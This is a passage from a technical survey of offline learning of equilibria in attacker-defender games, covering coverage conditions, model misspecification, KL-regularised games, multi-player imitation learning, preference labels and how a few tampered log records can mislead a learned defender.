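The equilibrium is a strict filter against a fully disguised attack, with a value of 0.7. The log lacks one cell in the equilibrium's row and one in its column, so C⋆ is infinite. But under the model, each missing payoff is a weighted average of the corner payoffs, and C_F is at most 4. If the model is right, the learner can find and confirm the equilibrium even if the log contains no half-disguised attacks.

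Predicting beyond the recorded range is much harder. The next table shows C_F for a strict filter against a fully disguised attack, when the log contains only two equally common levels of each setting:

| Recorded levels of a and b | C_F at a = b = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 4 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 100 |
| 0 and 0.1 | about 131,000 |

In the last row, a typical error in the log can grow about 360-fold. If every logged attack had the same degree of disguise, C_F would be infinite for any other degree, because the data could not separate the effect of disguise from other effects. Jiang and Xie describe the general rule for linear models, which is that the log must cover every direction in feature space that the target policy uses but need not cover every situation.

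Models in which few inputs interact also limit how fast errors grow. In *Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL*, Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues (2024) study payoffs that are sums of terms, each depending on one shared input and at most K − 1 others, where K is called the interaction rank. Suppose there are six inputs, drawn independently once the shared one is known, and any value of each can become up to C = 10 times as common as in the log. For general functions, the squared error can grow by a factor of about C⁶, or 1,000,000. If K = 2 for both the true payoff and the model, that factor is at most about 10,000, leaving out constants. This could help with attacks built from several separate choices, such as language, topic and disguise, but only if those choices rarely interact.

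### Realizability and completeness

Guarantees of this kind usually require two properties of the set F:

- Realizability: F contains the true value function of every pair of policies that the learner considers, including deviations.
- Completeness: for every function f in F, F also contains the function obtained by adding the expected next payoff to the average discounted prediction of f for the next state.

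In a one-step game nothing follows the payoff, so completeness only requires that F contain the true payoffs. Completeness is much more demanding in a longer game, because the learner compares each prediction with a target built from another prediction, and F has to represent all these intermediate targets as well as the final answer. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 example in which, without completeness, a standard method diverges even with unlimited data and a one-parameter model that contains the exact answer. They also cite a 2021 proof that realizability and ordinary coverage are not generally enough to evaluate even one fixed policy.

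Switching to a larger neural network is not always safe, because adding functions to a set can break completeness. For a single fixed pair of policies, a set containing only the true value function is both realizable and complete. If one wrong function is added, the set may lack the target built from that function and so no longer be complete. Some structured models avoid this problem. For example, if payoffs and transitions are both linear in known features, the set of linear functions of those features is complete. Research on games still relies on assuming completeness. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* adopted it as a standard assumption in 2026.

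Zhang and colleagues allow both properties to hold only approximately, but the resulting error does not shrink with more data. Leaving out constants, it adds

√(mean squared model error) × √C_F / (1 − γ)

to the bound on the gap. With a typical model error of 0.01, C_F = 100 and γ = 0.9, this comes to 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, when the total payoff can be at most 10. The model must also be accurate wherever a deviation may lead, and a test on held-out records from the same log cannot check that.

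### When the model is wrong

Suppose the strict filter misses half-disguised attacks because they fall between two of its rules, so the true payoff is 0.1 instead of the predicted 0.8. The model still fits every record in the log perfectly, but no choice of θ can fit both this payoff and the four corners, so the true payoff function is outside the model class.

The learner chooses the strict filter and predicts a payoff of at least 0.7. Against attackers who pick the three degrees of disguise equally often, the filter would average 0.57, not the predicted 0.8. An attacker who tries all three and keeps the most effective would reduce the payoff to 0.1. If the other predictions are correct, the value of this game is about 0.52, so the filter's exploitability is about 0.42. In the terms of the previous section, the unforeseen exploitation is 0.6.

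Pessimism does not prevent this. In a linear model, more records of the corners shrink the margin of error for every cell, including the one with the loophole. A learner that treated each cell separately would have scored the missing cells at 0 and guaranteed nothing.

A model's mistakes can be hard to detect from the log even when the log contains some of the relevant situations. Suppose a model omits an effect of size c that occurs only when the defender uses a new setting and the attacker uses a particular trick. If each does so independently in a share p of the records, the omission adds c²p² to the mean squared error on the log. With c = 0.5 and p = 0.05, that is 0.0006, which would be easy to overlook among noisy payoffs. *Rank Without an Oracle* (Wang, Cao and Tang, 2026) points out that the omission adds c²p once one player always takes the relevant action, which is 1/p times as much,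 or 0.0125 in this example. If the attacker always uses the trick and the learned defender always uses the new setting, it adds 0.25, 400 times as much as on the log.

If p is 0, the log is not enough to determine even which kind of model is right. Wang and colleagues prove this with two three-player games that share a log in which player 1 never takes a certain action. That action adds 0.1 to player 1's payoff in both games, but in the second it adds a further 0.2 whenever player 2 also takes a certain action. Switching to the unrecorded action would give player 1 an average of 0.50 in the first game and 0.55 in the second, but no test based on the log can tell the games apart better than a coin toss.

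Wang and colleagues therefore choose between candidate models by their errors on the joint policies those models recommend and on all one-player deviations from those policies, instead of by their average error on the log. They estimate these errors by reweighting held-out records, which requires knowing how often the logged players chose each action. They choose no model if any of these policies or deviations involves situations missing from the log, or if the estimates are too imprecise.

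The new method was tested on simulated three-player games, with success measured by how much a player could gain by deviating from the recommended joint policy. In one test, the true payoffs contained three-way interactions but the candidate models allowed only pairwise ones, so every candidate was wrong. Compared with the ordinary method, which selects a model by its average error on the log, the new method reduced the possible gain by 0.014 on average, in games whose payoffs ranged from 0.22 to 0.78. It did better in 49% of the 2,048 games, worse in 26%, and tied in the rest. When the new method refused to select a model, these figures use the ordinary method's selection.

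In a separate test where the candidates included a correct model, the method returned no answer in all 61,440 runs where one player's action never varied in the log, and returned one in 92% of the others. It also gives an upper bound on the possible gain from deviating. The bound held in every covered run but was loose, since the true gain was typically only 28% of it. Every bound was above 0.05.

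## Games tied to a reference policy

Unilateral coverage is hard to check in advance because it is defined relative to an unknown equilibrium. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* calls this problem the "Curse of the Unknown Optimum".

The objection matters more for planning data collection than for learning from an existing log. After learning, a pessimistic learner's low and high value estimates can show whether the log was good enough. But a company can't tell beforehand which records to collect, unless it requires full coverage.

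Several papers from April and May 2026 change the game by penalizing each player for departing from a known reference policy. Some then require coverage around that policy instead of around the equilibrium.

### The penalised game

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a policy μ is from its reference policy μ_ref:

KL(μ, μ_ref) = sum over a of μ(a) × ln(μ(a) / μ_ref(a)).

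It is zero if the two policies are the same and infinite if μ ever takes an action that μ_ref never takes. In a one-step game, the defender maximises and the attacker minimises

J(μ, ν) = V(μ, ν) − KL(μ, μ_ref)/η + KL(ν, ν_ref)/η.

A larger η means a weaker penalty. With ten actions and a uniform reference policy, a policy that always takes the same action has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, from the reference. If payoffs go up to 1, keeping the penalty at 0.1 or less requires an η of at least about 23. Developers use the same kind of penalty to keep a fine-tuned language model close to the original.

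The best response now has a simple form. The defender's probability of taking action a is proportional to

μ_ref(a) × exp(η × expected payoff of a),

and the attacker's formula has a minus sign in the exponent. The game has exactly one equilibrium, and in it both players take every action of their reference policies at least occasionally.

For one shift of the security game, with a fair coin as each player's reference policy, the equilibrium changes with η as follows:

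| η | Defender watches mail | Attacker chooses mail | Defender's guaranteed payoff, without penalties | Exploitability, without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (both follow the reference) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 0.303 | 0.611 | 0.652 | 0.015 |
| 23 | 0.316 | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.009 |
| No penalty | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |

### Coverage around a known policy

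Reference-anchored coverage is defined using the reference policies instead of the equilibrium. It requires the log to cover every situation that can arise when one player follows the reference policy, whatever the other does. Anyone who knows the reference policies can estimate the corresponding coverage coefficient before learning begins.

In the company's log, the rarest cell (a watched VPN under attack) makes up 2% of first shifts. If both reference policies pick each of their two actions half the time, a player who deviates alone can make any cell occur in at most half of all shifts, so the coefficient is 0.5/0.02 = 25. If the reference policies instead match how often each player took each action in the log, the coefficient is 1 divided by the share of the rarest single action (the defender watching the VPN), or 1/0.1 = 10.

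Tying a game to reference policies usually increases the number of cells the log must cover. In a 10 by 10 game with a single-cell equilibrium, ordinary unilateral coverage requires 19 cells. Uniform reference policies raise this to all 100, because each one uses every action. Coverage around the penalised equilibrium also requires all 100, since that equilibrium uses the same actions. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) makes the same point for a single decision-maker, where the log must contain every available action in every state that the penalised optimum reaches. Only a model that generalises between cells can reduce the coverage needed.

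A narrower reference policy also reduces the data coverage needed, because it shrinks the game. *Beyond Pessimism* considers only policies that keep to the reference policy's actions. If two players have ten actions each and their reference policies use three each, the game shrinks from 100 cells to nine.

### Why the error shrinks as 1/n

A penalised learner makes smaller mistakes because its policy changes gradually with its estimates. Suppose two options have true payoffs of 0.50 and 0.51, but their averages in the log are 0.52 and 0.51. A learner without a penalty picks the wrong option and loses 0.01. With a fair coin as the reference policy and η = 10, the learned policy gives the better option a probability of 0.475 instead of the optimal 0.525. The loss, including the penalty, is 0.0005.

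If the true difference and the errors are all ten times smaller, the unpenalised loss falls tenfold, to 0.001, and the penalised loss falls a hundredfold, to 0.000005, because it depends on the square of the error. Errors in averages shrink as 1/√n, so their squares shrink as 1/n.

The method in *Beyond Pessimism* has two steps. It finds the payoff function that fits the log with the smallest squared error, and then computes the equilibrium of the penalised game with those payoffs. It subtracts no bonus. To bound the Nash gap, let e be the largest error in the estimated payoff of any action against an opponent who plays the true penalised equilibrium. The proof then goes as follows:

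1. A player who departs from the best response loses exactly 1/η times the KL divergence between the two policies.
2. If two best responses rest on expected payoffs that differ by at most x, their divergence is at most η²x²/2. The loss is therefore at most ηx²/2, which is where the square comes from.
3. The learned pair of policies is within a distance of 2ηe of the true penalised equilibrium. Errors in the estimated payoffs could in principle matter most where both players depart from equilibrium. But the game is zero-sum, so whatever an error adds to the defender's payoff it takes from the attacker's, and these contributions cancel. Only errors along one-sided deviations remain.
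4. A player's expected payoffs can be wrong because of e or because the opponent's policy has moved by up to 2ηe. Putting both into step 2 limits each player's part of the Nash gap to (2η + 10η³)e².
5. With unilateral coverage, the average of e² is at most C times the mean squared error on the log. Least squares makes that error of order ln(M/δ)/n when there are M candidate payoff functions.

The Nash gap is therefore of order

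(η + η³) × C × ln(M/δ) / n.

This C measures coverage around the penalised equilibrium, so the theorem alone does not remove the circularity. The reference policy still gives an upper bound on C. If the reference policies are uniform over ten actions, for example, each action is at most ten times as likely under the equilibrium as under the reference, so in a tabular game C is at most ten times the reference-anchored coefficient.

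Liu's results for a single decision-maker show how much any method can gain from the penalty. In the worst case, the number of records needed for an error of ε is proportional to

1 / (ε × the larger of ε and 1/η).

The faster rate begins only when the target error is below 1/η, which is about 0.043 at η = 23. At that η, a learner aiming for an error of 0.1 needs the usual amount of data, and one aiming for 0.01 needs about a quarter of it. Like other lower bounds for a single decision-maker, this one applies to games.

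Even with a penalty, lucky records can mislead plain estimation, as in the mail-filter example. In Liu's version, the reference policy takes a main option half the time, and that option succeeds 75% of the time. The policy spreads the other half over a very large number of rare options, which succeed 50% of the time and typically have about one record each. If the penalty is weak, a learner using plain estimation puts at least half of its probability on rare options whose only record is a success, and loses at least 9% of the value of a success. A pessimistic learner's loss tends to zero. The example is compatible with the 1/n bound because that bound grows with the complexity of the payoff model, and here the number of unknown payoffs grows with the size of the log.

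### More players and more steps

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, extend the 1/n rate to one-step games with m players whose interests may partly overlap. They use reference-anchored coverage and obtain a Nash gap of order

m × η × exp(ηm) × C × ln(M/δ) / n.

The proof relies on the players choosing independently, not on the game being zero-sum. Each learned policy is a best response to the others in the estimated game. To first order, the error in a player's expected payoff therefore equals the error in what that player could earn by switching, and the two cancel. If the players coordinate their actions, these errors no longer cancel and the rate returns to 1/√n.

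The exponential comes from moving between the learned and reference policies. With payoffs between 0 and 1, an opponent's action is at most exp(η) times as likely under the learned policy as under the reference policy. With m − 1 opponents, the factor is exp(η(m − 1)), which Chen and Zhang round up to exp(ηm). At η = 23 and m = 2, exp(η(m − 1)) is about 10¹⁰ and exp(ηm) is about 10²⁰.

Both are far too large for this example, since an action with a reference probability of 1/10 can never become more than ten times as common. Suppose the log is spread evenly over a 10 by 10 table, so that C = 10. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a Nash gap of 0.1 requires about 5 × 10²³ records with the published constant, but only 46,000 with a factor of 10. The cap helps less if the reference policy has very rare actions, since the factor can be as large as a billion for an attack with a reference probability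 of one in a billion.

*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, which introduced reference-anchored coverage, has a similar bound with the unrounded exponential. The paper considers games in which one shared function approximately tracks what each player gains by switching strategies.

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* proposes an algorithm called ROSE, which works backwards from the last step, fits values by least squares and solves a penalised game in each state. A self-play version replaces the exact solution with T rounds in which both players gradually adjust their policies. This adds an error that shrinks as 1/√T. Both versions require coverage around the penalised equilibrium.

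Their theorem has a side condition that all but empties it. With α as the smallest positive probability in the reference policies, the published condition can be rearranged to

η + ln(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²).

If a reference policy mixes two or more actions in any state, α is at most 1/2 and ln(1/α) is at least 0.69, but the right-hand side of the condition is never more than 0.25. The condition can therefore hold only if the reference policies never randomise, and then the penalty forces both players to copy them exactly. As published, the theorem does not establish the 1/n rate for any Markov game in which there is something to learn. Dropping the logarithm would not help much, because a ten-step game would still need an η of 0.0025 or less. Even if one action were worth 10 more than another, its odds relative to the other could then rise by only 2.5%.

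| Source | Game | Coverage around | Dependence of the bound on η | Size at η = 23, two players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Pessimism* | Two players, one step | Penalised equilibrium | η + η³ | 12,000 |
| *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* | m players, one step | Reference policy | mη × exp(η(m − 1)) | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Chen and Zhang | m players, one step | Reference policy | mη × exp(ηm) | 5 × 10²¹ |
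| *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* | Two players, H steps | Penalised equilibrium | ηH⁵ + η³H⁹ | Ruled out by the side condition |

### What the penalty hides from the defender

A real attacker faces no penalty for unusual behaviour. The proof in *Beyond Pessimism* still requires one, because a tiny change in the estimates could otherwise switch the attacker's best response from one action to another.

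The penalised guarantee therefore has to be translated. If a defender's policy guarantees G in the penalised game, its real payoff against an attacker who always uses attack b is at least

G − ln(1/ν_ref(b)) / η.

At η = 23, the deduction is 0.10 for an attack that the reference policy uses with probability 1 in 10, 0.30 for 1 in 1,000 and 0.60 for 1 in a million. For an attack that the reference policy never uses, the deduction is infinite, so the guarantee does not cover it.

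Suppose again that no logged attacker tried the VPN, and the company uses the logged habits as reference policies. The penalised game then contains only attacks on mail, and the log covers it well. At η = 23, the defender in the penalised equilibrium watches mail in all but about one shift in a million. The Nash gap of this equilibrium is zero, yet an attacker who chooses the VPN gets in almost every time. A pessimistic learner with the VPN on its list of attacks would at least have returned a guarantee of 0.

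The company can avoid this by choosing a reference attacker who uses every known attack equally often. With 1,000 attacks, the deduction is then at most 0.30 for each. But the log must contain records of all 1,000 attacks, or a model must predict the missing ones, so the company needs the same data as before. No choice of reference policy protects against attacks that nobody has listed.

Weakening the penalty brings the penalised game closer to the real one, but the bounds then require more data. With ten actions per player and uniform reference policies, a defender's ordinary exploitability is at most its penalised exploitability plus 2 ln(10)/η. Increasing η with the size of the log gives the following results:

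- With a bound that grows as η³/n, the best choice of η makes the total error shrink as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Pessimism needs four times as much.
- With a bound that grows as exp(2η)/n, the total error shrinks only as 1/ln n, and halving it means roughly squaring the number of records.

Better proofs might improve these rates, but probably not beyond the usual 1/√n. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why for a single decision-maker. Approximating the unpenalised optimum to within ε requires 1/η to be about ε/(H ln A), where A is the number of actions. This is typically smaller than ε, so the learner never reaches the range in which the faster rate applies. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage*, which shares two authors with the paper on penalised Markov games,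 returns to pessimism and the 1/√n rate for the unpenalised games.

The 1/n rates are thus most useful when staying close to the reference policy is a goal in itself. That can be true for a defender, such as a language model that should keep its general abilities, but is rarely true for an attacker.

### Checking a learned policy afterwards

The circularity disappears once the learner has a policy, because anyone can then check whether the log contains the attacks on that policy, regardless of how the learner found it.

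The 5,000-record log from the earlier example of pessimistic learning, with the same simplified margins, can be used to evaluate the defender in the table who watches mail 31.6% of the time (η = 23). For a single shift, the low estimates give this defender at least 0.61 against an attack on mail and 0.62 against an attack on the VPN. The company can therefore count on 0.61 without relying on the penalty, compared with a true guarantee of 0.658.

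The upper bound that comes with Wang and colleagues' model-selection method is a similar certificate for games with more players. It limits what any player could gain by switching to a fixed action while the others follow the recommended joint policy:

possible gain ≤ gain predicted by the model + model's error on the policy + model's largest error on any deviation.

Each error is a root mean squared error with a margin for chance. If the model predicts a gain of 0.02 and the errors are 0.05 and 0.08, no player can gain more than 0.15. Unlike the 1/n theorems, the certificate does not assume that the set of models contains the true payoffs, but it still requires records of every deviation it checks.

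In the simulated three-player games, the median certificate was 0.267. No deviation could gain more than 0.56, so the median certificate ruled out only about half of the range of possible gains. Among runs in which the log contained all the deviations, 29% produced a certificate of 0.2 or less. These figures use margins based on the variance in the data, and simpler margins gave a median of 0.464. When the noise varied between situations and every candidate model was wrong, the median rose to 0.40 and fewer than 1% of certificates were 0.2 or less.

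Noise is a problem because the squared errors include the randomness of the payoffs. The simulations used little noise, at most 0.02 in either direction in the main test. If each payoff is a win or a loss with even odds, both error terms are at least 0.5 even for a perfect model, and the certificate is useless. A log of blocked and successful attacks would often have this problem, but the simpler check above averages the noise out.

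The 5% error rate limits how often the method both returns an answer and gets the certificate wrong. If the method answered in only one case in ten, up to half of its certificates could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. This was not a problem in the three-player simulations, where the method nearly always answered when the log was adequate. With up to eight players, it answered less often and its certificates became less useful. In three of the nine combinations of player number and logging pattern, it missed the study's preset criterion even with 1.28 million samples.

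## Logs without reliable rewards

The results so far assume that every record includes a correct payoff, but many real logs do not meet this assumption. A record of expert play may show the players' actions but not their payoffs, human raters may have noted only which of two episodes they preferred, and someone with a stake in the outcome may have altered the records.

### Imitating equilibrium players

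Imitation learning copies an expert's actions instead of working out good actions from payoffs. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the learner chooses each action as often as the expert did in the same state. Refusals written as training examples for a chatbot are expert demonstrations. With no opponent, a learner that copies an expert closely mostly stays in states where the expert's choice is on record, but in a game, an attacker can lead it into states missing from the log.

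Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, show the problem with a game of three states. Play starts in state 1, where only the attacker's choice matters: b₁ leads to state 2 and b₂ leads to state 3. States 1 and 2 pay nothing. State 3 has these payoffs, with Δ a small positive number:

| State 3 | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 + Δ | −1 |
| a₂ | −1 | 1 |

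With Δ = 0.5, the equilibrium defender plays a₁ with probability 4/9 and guarantees 1/9. An attacker concedes 1/9 by entering state 3 against this defender and nothing by staying away. Equilibrium attackers therefore always go to state 2, so no log of equilibrium play, however long, includes state 3.

An imitator has to guess what to do in state 3. If it always plays a₁ there, an attacker can enter that state, answer with b₂ and reduce the payoff to −1. The value of the whole game is 0, so the imitator's exploitability is 1. Freihaut and colleagues call the attacker's move irrational because it would be a mistake against the real expert, but it is the best response to this imitator.

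### Two coefficients for imitation

To measure coverage, Freihaut and colleagues compare how often the log and a deviating player visit each state. Let μᴱ and νᴱ be the experts' policies, and let ρ(s) be the share of the log's records at a given step that are in state s. For any pair of policies (μ, ν):

C(μ, ν) is the largest ratio of d(s) to ρ(s) over all steps and states. Here d(s) is the probability of reaching state s when μᴱ faces a best response to μ, or when νᴱ faces a best response to ν.

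Two values of this function matter:

- C(μᴱ, νᴱ) uses best responses to the experts themselves, so it includes only states that a sensible opponent of the experts might enter.
- C_max is the largest value of C(μ, ν) over all pairs of policies. It also includes states that someone would enter only against a weaker player.

If the three-state log contains only equilibrium play, C(μᴱ, νᴱ) is 1 and C_max is infinite. If the contest organisers start some rounds in state 3, so that this state makes up 1% of the records at the second step, C_max is 100. If Δ were 0, the attacker would lose nothing by entering state 3, even against the expert, and C(μᴱ, νᴱ) would also be infinite for the equilibrium-only log.

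Freihaut and colleagues prove that C_max is the coefficient that counts. For any method that learns only from the log, they state, there is a game with a finite C(μᴱ, νᴱ) and an infinite C_max in which the expected Nash gap is at least (H − 1)/60. More demonstrations do not reduce it. When C_max is finite, the number of records needed for a gap of ε compares as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

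- any method: at least C_max/ε²
- behaviour cloning: at most H⁴SA_max·C_max²/ε², where A_max is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions

Behaviour cloning is called rate-optimal because both expressions contain 1/ε², but their values can still differ greatly. For the three-state game with C_max = 100 and ε = 0.1, they are 10,000 and 96 million.

The published proof has a gap, because it measures the loss inside state 3 as if play began there. In the whole game, a defender who tosses a fair coin in state 3 gets at least 0 against any attack, which is all the equilibrium defender can guarantee. A cautious imitator can therefore avoid any loss in both games used in the proof.

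The argument works with different payoffs in state 3. Suppose one defender action gives a reward of 0.1 there and the other gives −1, whatever the attacker does, and that two games differ only in which action gives 0.1. Equilibrium attackers avoid state 3 in both games, so the logs are identical. A defender who chooses each action with equal probability averages −0.45 in state 3, and no other policy does better in both games. Every imitator therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.45 in one of the games, or 0.45(H − 1) if state 3 repeats until the end of the game. The lower bound of order C_max/ε² also still holds if the two games have slightly different mixed equilibria in state 3, each with a value just above 0.

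### The right action in the right state

Unilateral coverage also includes state 3, since the attacker can reach it alone. If the log has payoffs, the records of that state can come from beginners choosing at random. But an imitator learns nothing useful from beginners, so it needs records of the equilibrium defender acting in state 3, even though equilibrium play never reaches that state.

However, an imitator needs less variety within each state than a learner that uses payoffs. Suppose the attacker has ten actions in some state and the equilibrium defender always plays the same action there. A learner that uses payoffs needs to see that action paired with each of the attacker's ten actions. An imitator needs only to see the defender's action, provided the log also covers the states that follow.

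The behaviour-cloning bound comes from an earlier paper by the same group, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, and its proof explains why C_max appears. Let μ̂ be the cloned defender and ν* the attacker's best response to it. The expert μᴱ earns at least V⋆ against any attacker, so

exploitability of μ̂ ≤ V(μᴱ, ν*) − V(μ̂, ν*).

The attacker is the same in both terms, so the difference depends only on how often μ̂ and μᴱ choose differently in the states that μᴱ and ν* reach together. On logged states this disagreement shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of demonstrations, and the coefficient converts it into disagreement on the states that ν* reaches. But ν* depends on the clone's mistakes and, as in Cui and Du's proof, nobody can predict it. The log therefore has to cover best responses to every possible defender.

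The earlier paper also proves that knowing the transition rules does not help when C(μᴱ, νᴱ) is infinite. An imitator may know exactly how the attacker can reach state 3 but not know what to do there. According to *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026), Tang and colleagues were the first to explicitly make the Nash gap the goal of multi-player imitation. They had already constructed a game in which the loss of any learner that has only the log grows in proportion to the game's length.

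### Asking the expert

The coverage coefficient disappears if the learner can play the game during training and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches. This violates the assumption that the log is fixed, but it shows how much the missing records matter.

| Method | Order of expert queries | Increase when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|
| MAIL-BRO | SA_max² / ((1 − γ)⁴ε⁴) | 16 times |
| MURMAIL | H¹²S⁴A_max⁵ / ε⁸ | 256 times |
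| MAIL-WARM | H⁷S³A_max³ / ε² | 4 times |

MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL come from the earlier paper. MAIL-BRO makes fewer queries than MURMAIL but needs an oracle, a separate procedure that returns a best response to any policy. MAIL-WARM, from the October 2025 paper, needs no oracle, and no method can improve on its dependence on ε.

To train a defender, MAIL-WARM works like this:

1. The expert defender plays throughout, and the learner controls the attacker.
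2. For every state and step, the learner trains attackers whose only aim is to reach that state at that step. The game's real payoffs play no part.
3. The learner draws attackers at random from this collection, lets them play against the expert and records the expert's actions.
4. It applies behaviour cloning to these records.

Any state that a deviating attacker can reach with non-negligible probability now has a coverage ratio of at most 2SA_maxH. In effect, the learner builds the defender's half of unilateral coverage, with expert play in every state.

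Freihaut and colleagues tested the methods on a two-player race on a 3 by 3 grid with 72 possible pairs of positions. The exploitability of behaviour cloning levelled off despite more demonstrations, though at a lower level when the demonstrations mixed several equilibria and so covered more states. Exploitability kept falling for both MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries.

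The theory assumes that the expert plays the equilibrium even in strange states. A human expert who has never seen such a state may not know the right action, and the learner would copy the mistake.

### What imitation error reveals about exploitability

Developers can measure how closely a clone matches the expert. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) examines when a close match implies low exploitability.

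Suppose the clone matches the experts perfectly, visiting the same states and taking the same actions equally often. If the experts visit every state, the clone is an exact copy and its Nash gap is zero. If they leave some states unvisited, the gap can be proportional to 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the game. The largest possible gap grows at the same rate, so even a perfect match may give almost no protection against an adversary.

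Logs that record the experts' states but not their actions can leave a learner with a large gap, even if the experts visit every state. In a cooperative game with three states, Bergerault and colleagues construct a clone that visits each state exactly as often as the experts but takes different actions. Its gap is at least (5/3)/(1 − γ), and no gap can exceed 2/(1 − γ).

One case is much easier. If every expert's policy is a best response to anything the others might do, known as a dominant strategy, then

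Nash gap ≤ 2n·ε_BC / (1 − γ)².

Here n is the number of players. The imitation error ε_BC is the sum of the absolute differences between the learned and expert action probabilities, averaged over the states the experts visit, for the worst-matched player. The bound holds without coverage of other states. With two players and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires an ε_BC of at most 0.00025, or choosing differently from the expert in about one decision in 8,000.

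However, the assumption rules out most security problems. An attacker with a dominant strategy has the same best attack whatever the defender does, so it gains nothing by changing its attack to exploit a clone's weaknesses. The attacker in the three-state game has no dominant strategy, because it should enter state 3 against a bad imitator but not against the expert.

Between these extremes, Bergerault and colleagues add a term δ(ε_BC) to the numerator of the bound. This term measures how much a player's best response can change when the other players' policies change slightly. It ranges from 0 for dominant strategies to 2 when a tiny change can reverse the response everywhere. At 2, the bound exceeds the largest possible gap, so it is useless. Penalties that make players randomise can keep δ smaller, but using the bound still requires knowing δ for the game in question, which can't be determined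 from the demonstrations alone.

They also prove that calculating the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given imitation error is as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general two-player game, even if the rules are known. The proof relies on games whose players have partly shared interests and does not extend to zero-sum tables, which are easy to solve.

### Preference labels

A preference log contains pairs of episodes and, for each player, a label showing which of the two that player's raters preferred. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the label depends on the total payoffs R₁ and R₂ of the two episodes:

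probability of preferring episode 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

An episode with a 1-point advantage wins 73% of comparisons, and one with a 0.1-point advantage wins only 52.5%. Estimating a small advantage to within a typical error of 0.1 points takes about 400 comparisons of the same two episodes.

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that learning from preferences requires broadly the same coverage as learning from recorded payoffs, namely unilateral coverage. Covering only the equilibrium (single-policy coverage) is not enough. If it were, a method could also learn from recorded payoffs with that coverage by first converting them into artificial preferences, and Cui and Du proved that learning from payoffs with single-policy coverage is impossible. To show that unilateral coverage is enough, the paper adapts Cui and Du's strategy-wise bonus and picks the joint policy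 with the smallest pessimistic estimate of the Nash gap. This search is too slow for practical use.

Unilateral coverage is a stricter requirement here, because the labels give only differences in payoff between episodes. The log must contain the relevant situations, so that the learner can estimate transitions, and it must contain episodes that differ in the right ways, so that the learner can estimate payoffs.

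Suppose raters in the one-shift security game only compare shifts that faced the same attack. With enough labels, the learner finds that watching mail is 0.5 better than watching the VPN when the attack is on mail, and 1 worse when it is on the VPN. The log covers all four cells, but these differences don't determine the equilibrium. Against a mail attack, the payoffs for watching mail and the VPN could be 1 and 0.5, as in the original game, or 0.7 and 0.2. The defender should watch mail 33% of the time in the first case and 53% in the second. Identifying the equilibrium requires comparisons between shifts that faced different attacks.

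Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of payoffs, because adding the same amount to every episode's payoff changes neither the labels nor the equilibria. A learner can therefore estimate how exploitable a policy is but can't guarantee a particular payoff, such as blocking at least 60% of attacks.

The same paper tested different mixtures of data in four simulated environments. The researchers trained expert players, saved half-trained versions as rookies, and generated preference labels from the true scores. In "unilateral" episodes, one player is a rookie and the rest are experts, and in "random" episodes, everyone acts at random. The table gives average scores in two cooperative environments: Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen, and Reference, where each player knows only the other's destination.

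| Log | Expert | Unilateral | Rookie | Random | Overcooked | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 239 | −18.9 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 222 | −18.8 |
| Mix-Expert | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 35 | −18.8 |
| Pure-Expert | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3 | −29.0 |

In Overcooked, replacing a third of the expert episodes in Mix-Expert with unilateral ones raised the score from 35 to 222. The same change made no difference in Reference, where adding random episodes to pure expert play did help. In Spread, every mixture gave almost the same score. In Tag, a chase game, the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

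The paper presents these results as confirmation of its coverage theorem, but they are weak evidence about adversaries. The scores measure how well the learned players cooperate, not how much a player could gain by deviating, and in Tag the researchers kept the fleeing player's policy fixed. It is also unclear whether Mix-Expert lacks unilateral coverage, since random play can in principle produce every joint action. Pure expert data, at least, may have failed simply because labels on pairs of nearly identical expert episodes contain little information. In Reference, the payoff model trained on such labels gave almost the same prediction everywhere.

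### Tampered records

Pessimism protects a learner from missing records but not from false ones. In the company's log of 5,000 first shifts, again treated as a one-shift game, 900 records show a failure to stop a VPN attack while watching mail. Suppose a tamperer changes 450 of these, or 9% of the log, to successes. With the same simplified margins as before, the pessimistic learner watches mail 47% of the time and calculates a minimum payoff of 0.70, when the true minimum is 0.53.

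A tamperer who chooses records well needs far fewer of them:

| First shift | Records | Share blocked, original | Share blocked, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch mail, attack mail | 3,600 | 1 | 1 |
| Watch mail, attack VPN | 900 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Watch VPN, attack mail | 400 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Watch VPN, attack VPN | 100 | 1 | 0 |

The altered log differs from the original in 110 records, or 2.2%. In it, watching mail has the better average against both attacks, so a learner who trusts the averages always watches mail. An attacker who chooses the VPN then succeeds every time, and the defender's exploitability is 2/3, the worst possible in this game.

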